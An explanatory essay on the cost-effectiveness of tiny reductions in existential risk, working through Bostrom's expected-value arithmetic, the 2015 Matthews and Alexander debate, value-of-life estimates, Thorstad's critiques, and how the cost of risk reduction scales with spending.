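# Can a very small reduction in existential risk be worth its cost?

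## The calculation and the dispute over it

Existential risk is the probability of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the main case, and the events that worry researchers include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments, foundations and private donors spend money to make such events less likely. Any one project usually changes the probability very little, but its defenders argue that if enough depends on humanity's survival, even a tiny reduction in the risk could do more good than the same money spent on malaria or poverty. Critics answer that nobody can know probabilities that small, or that a sensible person would not act on them.

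The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. Someone who goes by expected value alone would choose that chance over saving four people for certain.

A percentage reduction in risk can be absolute or relative. A fall from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 10 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that the field's standard calculation only makes sense with the absolute figure, because it multiplies that figure by the number of lives. A 1 percent relative cut in a risk of one in 10,000 is an absolute cut of only one in a million. From here on, "risk reduction" means the absolute drop. A convenient unit is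 the basis point, a term from finance for 0.01 percentage points, or a probability of one in 10,000. A risk that goes from 10% to 9.99% has fallen by one basis point.

People often confuse two probabilities, the baseline risk and the risk reduction. The baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody carries out the project. The risk reduction is the amount by which the project lowers that probability. If the baseline is 10% and a project lowers it by one in a billion, the risk with the project is 9.9999999%. Someone who believes both numbers can consistently think that catastrophe is a serious possibility and that this project will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens.

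### Bostrom's multiplication

The most quoted version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He began with a future he considered conservative, in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life (a 1 followed by 18 zeros), or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8, or one in 100 million) gives an expected gain of 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million, which matches Bostrom's own figure. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but calls it misleading, because the 10^-8 is a cut in the risk that a catastrophe ever happens over the whole billion years, and people alive now control only a small part of that risk.

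Bostrom then dropped the conservative assumptions. If humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers, he estimated, the future could hold 10^54 life-years, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years. He gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and still calculated that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth, in expectation, "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

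The multiplication, step by step:

- Expected future lives: 10^52 × 0.01 = 10^50.
- Risk reduction: 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.
- Expected lives saved: 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30.
- Bostrom's stated figure: 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20.

So the product is ten billion times larger than the figure he gives. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about the same mismatch in a thread titled *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. A commenter wondered whether Bostrom had used the old British billion, a million million, but found that the numbers still did not fit. With that billion, the reduction becomes 10^-26 and the product 10^24 lives, while Bostrom's phrase comes to 10^26, a hundred times as many. The two figures match exactly if one also counts every life-year as a life, though that may be a coincidence.

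On the modern meaning of "billion", Bostrom's slip led him to claim less than his premises support. The slip also hardly affects his conclusion, which is an uncomfortable feature of the argument. Because the calculation multiplies by 10^50 expected lives, an error of ten orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^10) doesn't change the conclusion.

### The objection from Vox

In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews described a conference for effective altruists, people who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He reported that when he questioned putting the risk from AI ahead of global poverty, the common reply was that even a very, very small chance of reducing that risk matters more, given 10^52 possible future people. Matthews thought this logic could defend almost anything, even giving $10 to a wizard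 who says he needs the money for a spell to prevent extinction. The wizard example is a version of the puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

His other objection is about knowledge, and it would stand even if one were happy to act on tiny probabilities. The probabilities in these arguments, he wrote, are "literally just made up". Suppose someone gives $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. Perhaps this lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-17. Multiply by 10^52 lives and the donation saves an expected 10^35 people. Or perhaps it lowers the risk by only about 10^-66, and then the expected result is a minute fraction of one life. Matthews had no faith that anyone understands the risks well enough to tell these two cases apart, and the whole recommendation hangs on which one is true. (He wrote the smaller number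 out in full. The blogger Scott Alexander counted its zeros as 10^-66, while the product Matthews gives, 10^-13 lives, implies 10^-65. Nothing turns on the difference.)

### Alexander's coincidences

Scott Alexander's reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), appeared on his blog Slate Star Codex within days. He agreed that arguments from minute probabilities are shaky, and said that people who work on AI risk don't depend on them or often use them. But he denied that there is no basis for choosing between Matthews's two numbers, writing that "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number".

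To show why, he made up a story. A researcher is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. With his finger over the key, a tornado sucks him into the sky, where a meteorite hits him and knocks him onto a roof. Terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his body, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the 2016 presidential election, and the winning lottery numbers in it match the ticket in his pocket. He had won the same lottery the week before. Alexander gave each event a rough probability:

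| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tornado picks him up in a given second | 10^-12 |
| Meteorite strikes him | 10^-16 |
| Terrorist bomb kills him | 10^-15 |
| The election is Trump against Sanders | 10^-4 |
| The election ends in a tie | 10^-2 |
| He wins the lottery twice running | 10^-16 |
| All of these together | 10^-65 |

Anyone who puts the chance that a $1,000 donation averts catastrophe at 10^-66 must therefore think the tornado story is ten times more likely than that, which hardly anyone believes on reflection.

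Alexander asked whether a conclusion holds for every number a person could seriously believe, without claiming to know the right one. In an example he took from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, an average doctor was estimated to save 4 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, weighted for health) a year by treating patients. The same doctor could buy about 300 by giving away $15,000, a tenth of her salary. The estimate of 4 is uncertain, but even if the true figure were fifty times higher, giving would still do more good. Alexander thought Bostrom's argument was robust in the same way, and that only a very implausible number would defeat it.

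Averaging strengthens his point. Someone who cannot choose between 10^-17 and 10^-66, and gives them even odds, has an expected risk reduction of 5 × 10^-18. Someone 99% sure of the smaller number still gets 10^-19. The larger number almost entirely determines the average, so being unable to tell the two cases apart weakens the argument less than Matthews supposed, as long as 10^-17 deserves some real credence.

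Whether it deserves any is harder to say, and the story of the tornado helps less than it seems to. The story sets a minimum probability for a particular event, such as a donation rescuing the world. But a risk reduction is a difference between two probabilities, which can be zero or negative. Matthews had raised this possibility himself when he remarked that more AI research "might increase the likelihood" of the disaster that the researchers fear. If a grant has some chance of helping and a similar chance of doing harm, a chain of coincidences can't show which chance is larger.

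Alexander also confused the baseline risk with the reduction in risk. He pointed out, correctly, that astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike, that this chance is far above 10^-66, and that the argument for preventing extinction applies to asteroids too. But the frequency of asteroid strikes is a baseline risk, and Matthews was asking how much $1,000 would reduce such a risk.

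### What the other replies added

Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), complained that Matthews had treated reasons to be unsure whether AI safety work succeeds as reasons to think success astronomically unlikely. Carey argued that deep uncertainty should move a guess towards 50%. That can't be right for a single donation, as a commenter under the post pointed out, because given what such work costs, nobody should put the chance that $1,000 succeeds at 25%. The same commenter offered a more charitable reading of Matthews, in which his two numbers were only examples. On this reading, his point was that the evidence supports 10^-15 no better than any other tiny positive number, while the case for donating needs the true figure to be above some particular level. Someone in the thread replied that one should start from the record of other attempts to make technology safer,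 which is sensible, though no one there went on to do it.

Carey's better argument was a comparison he took from Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, and noted that nobody tells volunteers to stay home because the odds are low and the payoff high. Carey added that it would take a lot of argument to show that AI safety projects have much worse odds than that. The comparison shows that people accept one-in-a-million chances of doing something important without finding this paradoxical. But it is weak as an estimate for AI safety, because Wiblin could work from vote totals and the number of active campaigners, and because a volunteer gives far more than a cheque for $1,000.

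MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) addressed a misunderstanding that had spread from the conference. Bostrom had said on a panel that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, and Matthews, among others, seems to have taken this to mean that catastrophe was improbable. When asked about it afterwards, Bostrom explained that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world, and he too compared the work to volunteering for a presidential campaign. MIRI held that catastrophe from AI was highly probable if nobody acted. It said that it would drop the subject if it thought otherwise, and that it did not want people to donate "just in case".

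MIRI also quoted its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2013 had rejected arguments from tiny probabilities while accepting that a single dollar changes the probability of a good outcome only slightly. In his view, those arguments rely on a route to a good outcome that is very unlikely to work at all, whereas a dollar's effect is tiny because it is a small share of a large effort. If a $1 billion programme lowered the risk by one percentage point, an average $1,000 of it would account for a reduction of 10^-8, which is unremarkable. Yudkowsky did not accept such tiny probabilities for whole organisations. *Pascal's Wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs* describes him dismissing as false modesty the claim that safe AI matters enormously but that MIRI has only a tiny chance of helping to bring it about.

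This clears MIRI, but not the people Matthews had talked to, of the charge of reasoning like the wizard's victim. Another attendee confirmed in the comments under Carey's post that he had heard the same reasoning at the conference. A high baseline risk also doesn't show how much a donation would lower that risk. The one percentage point in the example above is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Matthews stayed close to the movement. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), he writes warmly about what effective altruism had done for him and others, but still worries about its drift towards longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.

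### A test for a project

Both sides in 2015 were arguing about the same inequality. A project is worth funding if

**(risk reduction × value at stake) ÷ cost > value per dollar of the best alternative.**

The right-hand side is easier to estimate. Thorstad uses an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria, so $1,000 saves 0.2 lives. The left-hand side has three unknowns: how far the project lowers the risk, how much value is at stake, and what a reduction of that size costs. Even the cost is uncertain, because donors know how much they are giving but not how much others must add before the risk falls at all.

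The test gives a clear answer with Matthews's numbers. If 10^52 lives are at stake, spending $1,000 on reducing the risk saves more expected lives than spending it on bed nets whenever it lowers the risk by more than 2 × 10^-53. A reduction of 10^-17 passes easily and one of 10^-66 fails, and Alexander is right that only an implausibly small reduction fails. But if the future holds 10^16 lives, Bostrom's conservative figure, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^-17. A reduction of 10^-17 then saves an expected 0.1 lives, half as many as the bed nets would, while a reduction of 10^-12 saves 10,000. Alexander's argument about coincidences doesn't rule out either 10^-17 or 10^-12.

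## What a small reduction is worth

How small a risk reduction can be and still justify its cost depends on whose lives count and on what else the money could buy. The break-even reduction is the smallest risk reduction that makes a given sum as well spent as on a stated alternative. If the alternative is a charity that saves lives at a known cost, then

**break-even reduction = lives the charity would save with the money ÷ lives lost in the catastrophe.**

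### Counting only people alive today

Suppose extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and count only their lives. Lowering the risk by one basis point (one in 10,000) then saves 8 billion ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, a malaria charity would need $4 billion to save as many. The charity could save 200 people with $1 million. To save at least as many in expectation, a $1 million project must lower the risk of extinction by at least 200 ÷ 8 billion = 2.5 × 10^-8, or one in 40 million.

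The $5,000 figure is still about right. *Want to help save the most lives possible?*, a guide for donors, cites GiveWell's estimate that the groups it recommends can save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. At those prices, a one-basis-point reduction in risk is worth $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion, and the break-even reduction for $1 million is between 2.3 × 10^-8 and 3.6 × 10^-8. GiveWell (2017), on a page updated in April 2025, says its estimates include administrative costs and rough adjustments for side effects such as drug resistance, but leave out some costs and benefits. A reader of Ozy's blog post *How Much Money Saves A Life?* argued that the figure refers to actual lives, not a mixture of benefits worth as much as a life.

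Age changes the comparison a little. Malaria kills mostly young children, while extinction would kill people of every age. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average person alive has 40 left, the break-even reduction rises by half, to about 3.8 × 10^-8. Timing can matter more. A project that lowers the risk of a catastrophe in 2090 protects few people alive today, because most of them will have died by then. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore care mainly about risks in the next few decades.

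### What people pay for their own safety

Governments usually judge a safety measure by how much their citizens would pay to be safer, rather than by comparing it with bed nets. Economists express this amount as the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not on the price they would put on their own certain death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

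Economists estimate the figure by asking people directly or by observing their behavior, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this ordinary method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Their definition is broader than existential risk because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

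They build up the risk to an average American in steps:

- The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3% chance from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war.
- If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.83. That leaves a 17% risk per century.
- A constant risk of 1.85% per decade adds up to 17% over ten decades.
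- The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk is at least 5/9 × 1.85% = 1.03% per decade.
- Some Americans will die of something else first, which brings the figure to about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. The items they price come to $319.6 billion over ten years, and they allow for $400 billion. They assume that the package lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points. The benefit to Americans is then:

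- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 × 330 million people = about 181,500 lives.
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

The calculation uses the lowest official value of a life and a high discount rate, and it puts all of the government's spending at the start and all of the benefit at the end. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The package passes a cost-benefit test without counting foreigners or people not yet born.

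The weakest number is the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", and their best guess is 0.5 points. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the risk they start from, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. On their cautious assumptions the package breaks even at 0.062 points, so it would still be worth its cost if the true reduction were a third smaller than the estimate, but not if it were half the estimate. With the main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

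The result also depends on how one values health. Shulman and Thornley report that if a year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, a yardstick for medical spending, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. But they also have an argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't rely on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad occur about once a century, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

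A donor might still refuse to pay for the package. Worldwide, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 per life. A reduction of 0.5 points would bring that down to $16,000. Malaria charities save lives for much less than either figure, although the best items in the package may cost far less per life than the average. Americans will pay over a thousand times more to save an American life than it costs to save a child from malaria, so a policy can be well worth its cost to the US government even if a philanthropist could save more lives by giving the money elsewhere.

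### Whether the value of a life holds at tiny risks

Studies of the value of a statistical life often deal with risks of around one in 10,000. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to have a court stop a particle accelerator in case it destroyed the planet, discusses whether their results apply to much smaller risks. The American judge Richard Posner had noted that the payment people want for facing a risk doesn't rise in proportion to it. They might demand an infinite sum to face a one in two chance of death, for example. He therefore valued a life at only $50,000 for the minute risk from an accelerator. The article argues that a life is worth the same however likely its loss may be. Multiplying $5 million by 6 billion people, it puts the loss at $30 quadrillion before counting future generations, a hundred times what Posner's figure would give.

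If $50,000 replaced $7 million in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the benefit would fall from $646 billion to less than $5 billion. But their package lowers each American's risk by 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, and people do pay to avoid risks of that size. A $1 million project is harder to value. It breaks even if it is worth a third of a cent to each American, and no survey or wage study can detect what people would pay for such a small reduction in risk. It makes sense to value such a project as a share of a larger programme, because hundreds of thousands of these projects together could reduce risk by an amount that people would clearly pay for.

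### What a planner would give up

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a benevolent planner would sacrifice on humanity's behalf to avoid extinction from AI. In their model, an AI able to do all economically valuable work takes over the main decisions. Consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year if the AI's goals match human interests, and humanity dies out if they don't. The planner can remove the risk by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year, for ever.

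The estimates of the share of consumption the planner would give up assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With wellbeing discounted at 3% a year, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later. This second share stays above 10% at every growth and discount rate tested.

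A basis point is much smaller than that, but the formula still applies. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, the share of annual consumption worth giving up to remove an immediate risk p is 1 − e^(−20.8p). This reproduces the 87.5% and gives about 0.2% for one basis point, or about $39 billion every year at the 2023 level of US consumption. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, a basis point is worth a single payment of $65 billion.

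Growiec and Prettner also consider a much smaller danger, a yearly extinction risk that rises with consumption but never exceeds one in a million. They report that the planner would give up about 1% of consumption to avoid it. That figure looks ten times too high, because the method that reproduces their other results gives at most 0.1%.

They also ask how much risk the planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth, and the answer depends heavily on how far consumption today exceeds the minimum at which life has no value. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The published numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, roughly what one gets by counting in dollars a year and setting the minimum at one dollar. At that level of consumption, further growth adds almost nothing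 to wellbeing. If people today consumed 100 times the minimum, the planner would accept a risk of about 6%. The same change lowers the price of a basis point under logarithmic utility only from 0.2% of consumption to 0.15%.

### Counting future generations

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They think a government that treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming moral loss would have to cut pensions, medical care and much else for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would vote it out. A private donor doesn't have to win elections, and can count future people too.

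Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, and disputes how many of them a risk reduction would save. The simplest model, which Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed, gives every century that humanity survives the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is

**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.**

If humanity survives this century, it gains v for the century itself and can expect v(1 − r) ÷ r more from later ones, for a total of v ÷ r. A project that lowers this century's risk by d therefore adds **d × v ÷ r**.

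If a century is worth 10 billion lives and the risk is a constant 20% per century, a one-basis-point reduction in risk is worth 0.0001 × 10 billion ÷ 0.2 = 5 million lives. At 10% it is worth 10 million. Saving that many people at $5,000 each would cost $25 billion or $50 billion, so the break-even reduction for $1 million is 4 × 10^-9 or 2 × 10^-9. These are only six to twelve times smaller than the break-even of 2.5 × 10^-8 when only people alive today are counted.

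In a summary of another paper by Thorstad, Riley Harris explains that, under this formula, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most one century of human life, because d can't be larger than r. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. A reduction of one basis point is worth less when the risk is high, because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. Pessimists about extinction therefore have a weaker case for preventing it than optimists do, unless reducing the risk by a basis point also costs much less when the risk is high, as it may well do.

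Thorstad's objection that Bostrom's calculation uses the risk over a billion years follows from the same reasoning. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, is 0.8^10,000,000, which is a decimal point followed by more than 969,000 zeros. Removing this century's risk would multiply that chance by only 1.25. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. So if the risk stays high, nobody who can affect only the next hundred years could achieve the "tiny" reduction of 10^-8 in cumulative risk.

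Thorstad reworks a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed that $250 billion spent on biosecurity would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its level. If that risk is 2% per century and 10^16 years of human life are at stake, the spending costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes the other risks humanity faces, for a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 even if the cut is permanent. If the cut lasts only for this century, the spending saves 10^12 × 0.01 × 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 10^9 years of life, at $250 each. His benchmark for global health charities is about $100 per year of life. But if the total risk is only 1% per century, all of it biological, the same formula gives a cost of $25, which is below that benchmark.

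### How many people there will be

The 10 billion lives per century are an assumption too. Thorstad points out that Bostrom and others estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, while demographers predict how many there will be. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman worldwide. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. By comparison, William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, had described a future with 50 million billion people.

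Thorstad doubts that groups with high fertility will reverse the decline, because their birth rates are falling too and children don't reliably inherit their parents' views about family size. He also doesn't expect technology to reverse it, because washing machines and fertility treatment have already made parenthood easier and people still have fewer children.

With 30 billion future people and no later risk, cutting extinction risk by one basis point is worth 3 million future lives, nearly four times the number it saves among the living. Even under this bleak projection, then, extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, though not astronomically worse. The projection also extends over many centuries a habit that has changed completely within one. Someone who is 99% sure of it and gives the remaining 1% to a future of 10^14 people should still expect about 10^12 future people.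 As with the probabilities in Matthews's example, the large number dominates the average unless one is almost certain it is wrong.

Settling other stars would not remove the problem of background risk. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending $1 million to reduce extinction risk does more good than spending it on global health only if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would not move on until their planet became crowded. If they take a thousand years to fill each planet, and the next star is five light-years away, the later risk must be below about 0.15% per century.

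### If the danger passes

Most of Thorstad's results depend on the risk staying high. Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which new technology has made the risk unusually high, and that the risk will become very low if humanity survives it.

If the risk is 20% this century and s in every later one, lowering this century's risk by d adds d × v ÷ s. With s at 0.01%, a reduction of one basis point is worth 10 billion lives, 2,000 times as many as at a constant 20%. The value remains in the billions only if the dangerous period is short. If the 20% risk lasts for three centuries, the same reduction is worth 6.4 billion lives. If it lasts for fifty, the figure is 5.2 million, about the same as if the danger never passed.

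How long a project's effect lasts also matters. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán contrasts a law that the next government repeals after five years with an asteroid shield that works for thousands of years. In one of his examples, the world lasts at most 10,000 years, and the risk is about 0.22% a year for the first century (20% in total) and 0.01% a year afterwards. A project halves the risk for only five years. By his formula, it adds the equivalent of about 29 years of the world as it is now. If the annual risk stayed at 0.22% after the first century, the same project would add only 2.5 years.

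In *High risk, low reward*, the paper that Harris summarises, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall. The first is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but he finds no precise version persuasive. The second, a better argument from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties the risk to consumption, when the worst dangers seem to come from technology, and that more spending may not be enough. The third is that humanity will settle other planets, which would protect it from some disasters but probably not from engineered diseases or hostile AI. He concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is "not well supported".

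A commenter on Harris's summary complained that this leaves out the main reason people have for believing in a time of perils, which is that they expect advanced AI either to destroy humanity or to make it permanently safe. The commenter found the link to AI mentioned only in a footnote. Another commenter defended the omission, saying that the claim about AI is unproven and would need its own long argument. Growiec and Prettner's model includes the same assumption, since its extinction risk is zero forever once a well-behaved AI is in charge.

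*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions the constant risk he assumes. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of lasting a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a common assumption of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Uncertainty about the risk therefore moves the expected value of the future towards the optimistic estimate.

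Likewise, showing that the time of perils is poorly supported isn't enough to set it aside. If someone otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, giving even a one in 2,000 chance to the risk falling to 0.01% after this century doubles the value of a basis point. At a 1% chance, a basis point is worth about 105 million lives, and nearly all of that value comes from the scenario the person thinks is 99% likely to be false. Thorstad's doubts are good reasons for a low probability, but they don't show that it should be as low as one in 2,000.

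### When astronomical numbers are needed

The table gives the break-even reduction for $1 million under each valuation. The alternative is to save lives at $5,000 each, except in the row for American citizens, where the alternative is to leave the money with taxpayers.

| What counts | Value of one basis point | Break-even reduction for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today | $4 billion | 2.5 × 10^-8 |
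| 30 billion future people, no later risk | $15 billion | 6.7 × 10^-9 |
| All generations, constant 20% risk per century | $25 billion | 4 × 10^-9 |
| All generations, constant 10% risk per century | $50 billion | 2 × 10^-9 |
| American citizens, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures | $65 billion | 1.5 × 10^-9 |
| All generations, 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one | $50 trillion | 2 × 10^-12 |
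| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | $5 quadrillion | 2 × 10^-14 |

Only the last two rows depend on an astronomical future. A donor who counts only people alive today should still pay up to $4 billion for a one-basis-point reduction in risk, and the US government could pay $65 billion counting only the benefit to its own citizens. Astronomical numbers are needed to justify spending when $1 million buys a reduction much smaller than one in a billion, or to support the claim that preventing extinction outranks every other cause almost regardless of the price.

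## How the cost scales with the size of the reduction

In 2021 Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much donors should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. He tentatively answered that a project with a solid estimate behind it was worth funding at about $100 million. A reader then asked whether a reduction of 0.00001 percentage points would be a good buy at $100,000. Both the reduction and the cost are a thousand times smaller than in Zhang's answer, so the price per basis point is the same.

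Zhang said that it would be worth the cost, but that a lot depended on having a solid estimate, and he didn't know how anyone could get one for such a small effect. He added that finding, assessing and running a project takes expensive staff time, so good offers of this size would be rare. The most concrete example he could think of was protection against asteroids. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, so a $100,000 project that removed a tenth of it would lower existential risk by 10^-7, or 0.00001 percentage points. Zhang would fund that project if people outside the movement could run it with little supervision and it had almost no chance of doing harm.

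The asteroid estimate could be solid because it multiplies a small risk, which astronomers can estimate, by the large share of that risk removed, which engineers can debate. Subtracting the same 10^-7 from a 10% risk from AI would remove only a millionth of that risk, an effect too small to observe.

Assessment costs can also raise the price per basis point. Suppose it takes $20,000 of staff time to assess a proposal properly, and a funder rejects nine proposals for each one it accepts. The funder then spends $200,000 on assessment for each accepted project. This adds 0.2% to the cost of a $100 million project, but it triples the cost of a $100,000 project, raising its price from $100 million to $300 million per basis point.

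Funders can spend less time on each proposal. According to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a paper commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, the Long-Term Future Fund spends around an hour on each grant. This keeps down the cost of assessing small grants, but an hour is not enough to produce the solid estimate that Zhang wanted. Funders can also assess many similar projects as one programme. For AI safety research, the SoGive paper estimates what all the researchers together might achieve, which is large enough for people to have intuitions about, and divides that by the number of researchers. The result is an average, so the next researcher may achieve more or less.

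### Proportional, diminishing and stepped returns

Whether a reduction a thousand times smaller costs a thousand times less depends on how total risk reduction changes with total spending on the risk. If we plot reduction against spending, the slope at any point shows how much reduction the next dollar buys. Marginal cost is the cost of the next unit of reduction, and average cost is total spending divided by total reduction.

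If the cost is proportional to the size of the reduction, a very small reduction in existential risk can be worth its cost. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost rises in proportion to the amount removed. Few people would expect existential risk to work like this for long, because donors fund the cheapest measures first and because spending cannot reduce the risk further once none is left.

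With diminishing returns, each further dollar buys less than the one before. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a curve of this kind:

**risk = part that spending can't remove + removable part × e^(−effectiveness × spending).**

In Jones's baseline case, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything to reduce it, and no amount of spending can lower the risk below 0.5%. Each year's GDP spent removes half of the risk that spending can still remove, so the first lowers the risk to 0.75% and the second only to 0.625%. A thousandth of the reduction from the first year's GDP costs about 1/1,400 of a year's GDP, because the first dollars reduce the risk most. These numbers are assumptions, and he tries wide ranges for all of them, including cases in which spending achieves nothing.

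People estimating the cost of reducing a risk can easily forget that money may be able to remove only part of it. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to errors in rough estimates of this kind, gives the example of technical research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its author thinks that no amount of such research could bring the risk from rogue AI to about zero. Someone who estimates the research's effect as a share of the whole risk, rather than of the part it can affect, will underestimate the cost of reducing the risk.

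Returns can also be stepped, with little or no benefit until spending reaches a threshold. Half a railway carries no passengers, and half a defence system may protect nobody. A commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of COVID vaccines. At the start of the pandemic, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could cover distributing doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. If the threshold is known and nobody else is paying, a thousandth of the money buys nothing. A new field can have a threshold too. Another commenter, who had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, could not find any organisation working on it that could take the money.

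### Logarithmic returns

For most existential risks, nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is only one. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed how this uncertainty turns a step at the threshold into a smooth curve. He considered problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a theorem or building an economical fusion reactor, and whose difficulty they don't know even to the nearest factor of ten.

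He assumed that spending some amount D solves the problem completely and that spending less achieves nothing. D is unknown, so it needs a probability distribution. As a rough test of real ignorance, he suggested that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. A distribution that passes this test is wide and fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, so he approximated it as flat between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. D is then as likely to lie between $100 million and $200 million as between $10 billion and $20 billion.

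The rest is a short calculation, using natural logarithms:

- The chance that spending z is enough is the share of the range already covered: ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x).
- The chance that one more dollar makes the difference is the slope of that curve: 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)).

Each doubling of total spending raises the chance of success by the same amount, so the return on the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent.

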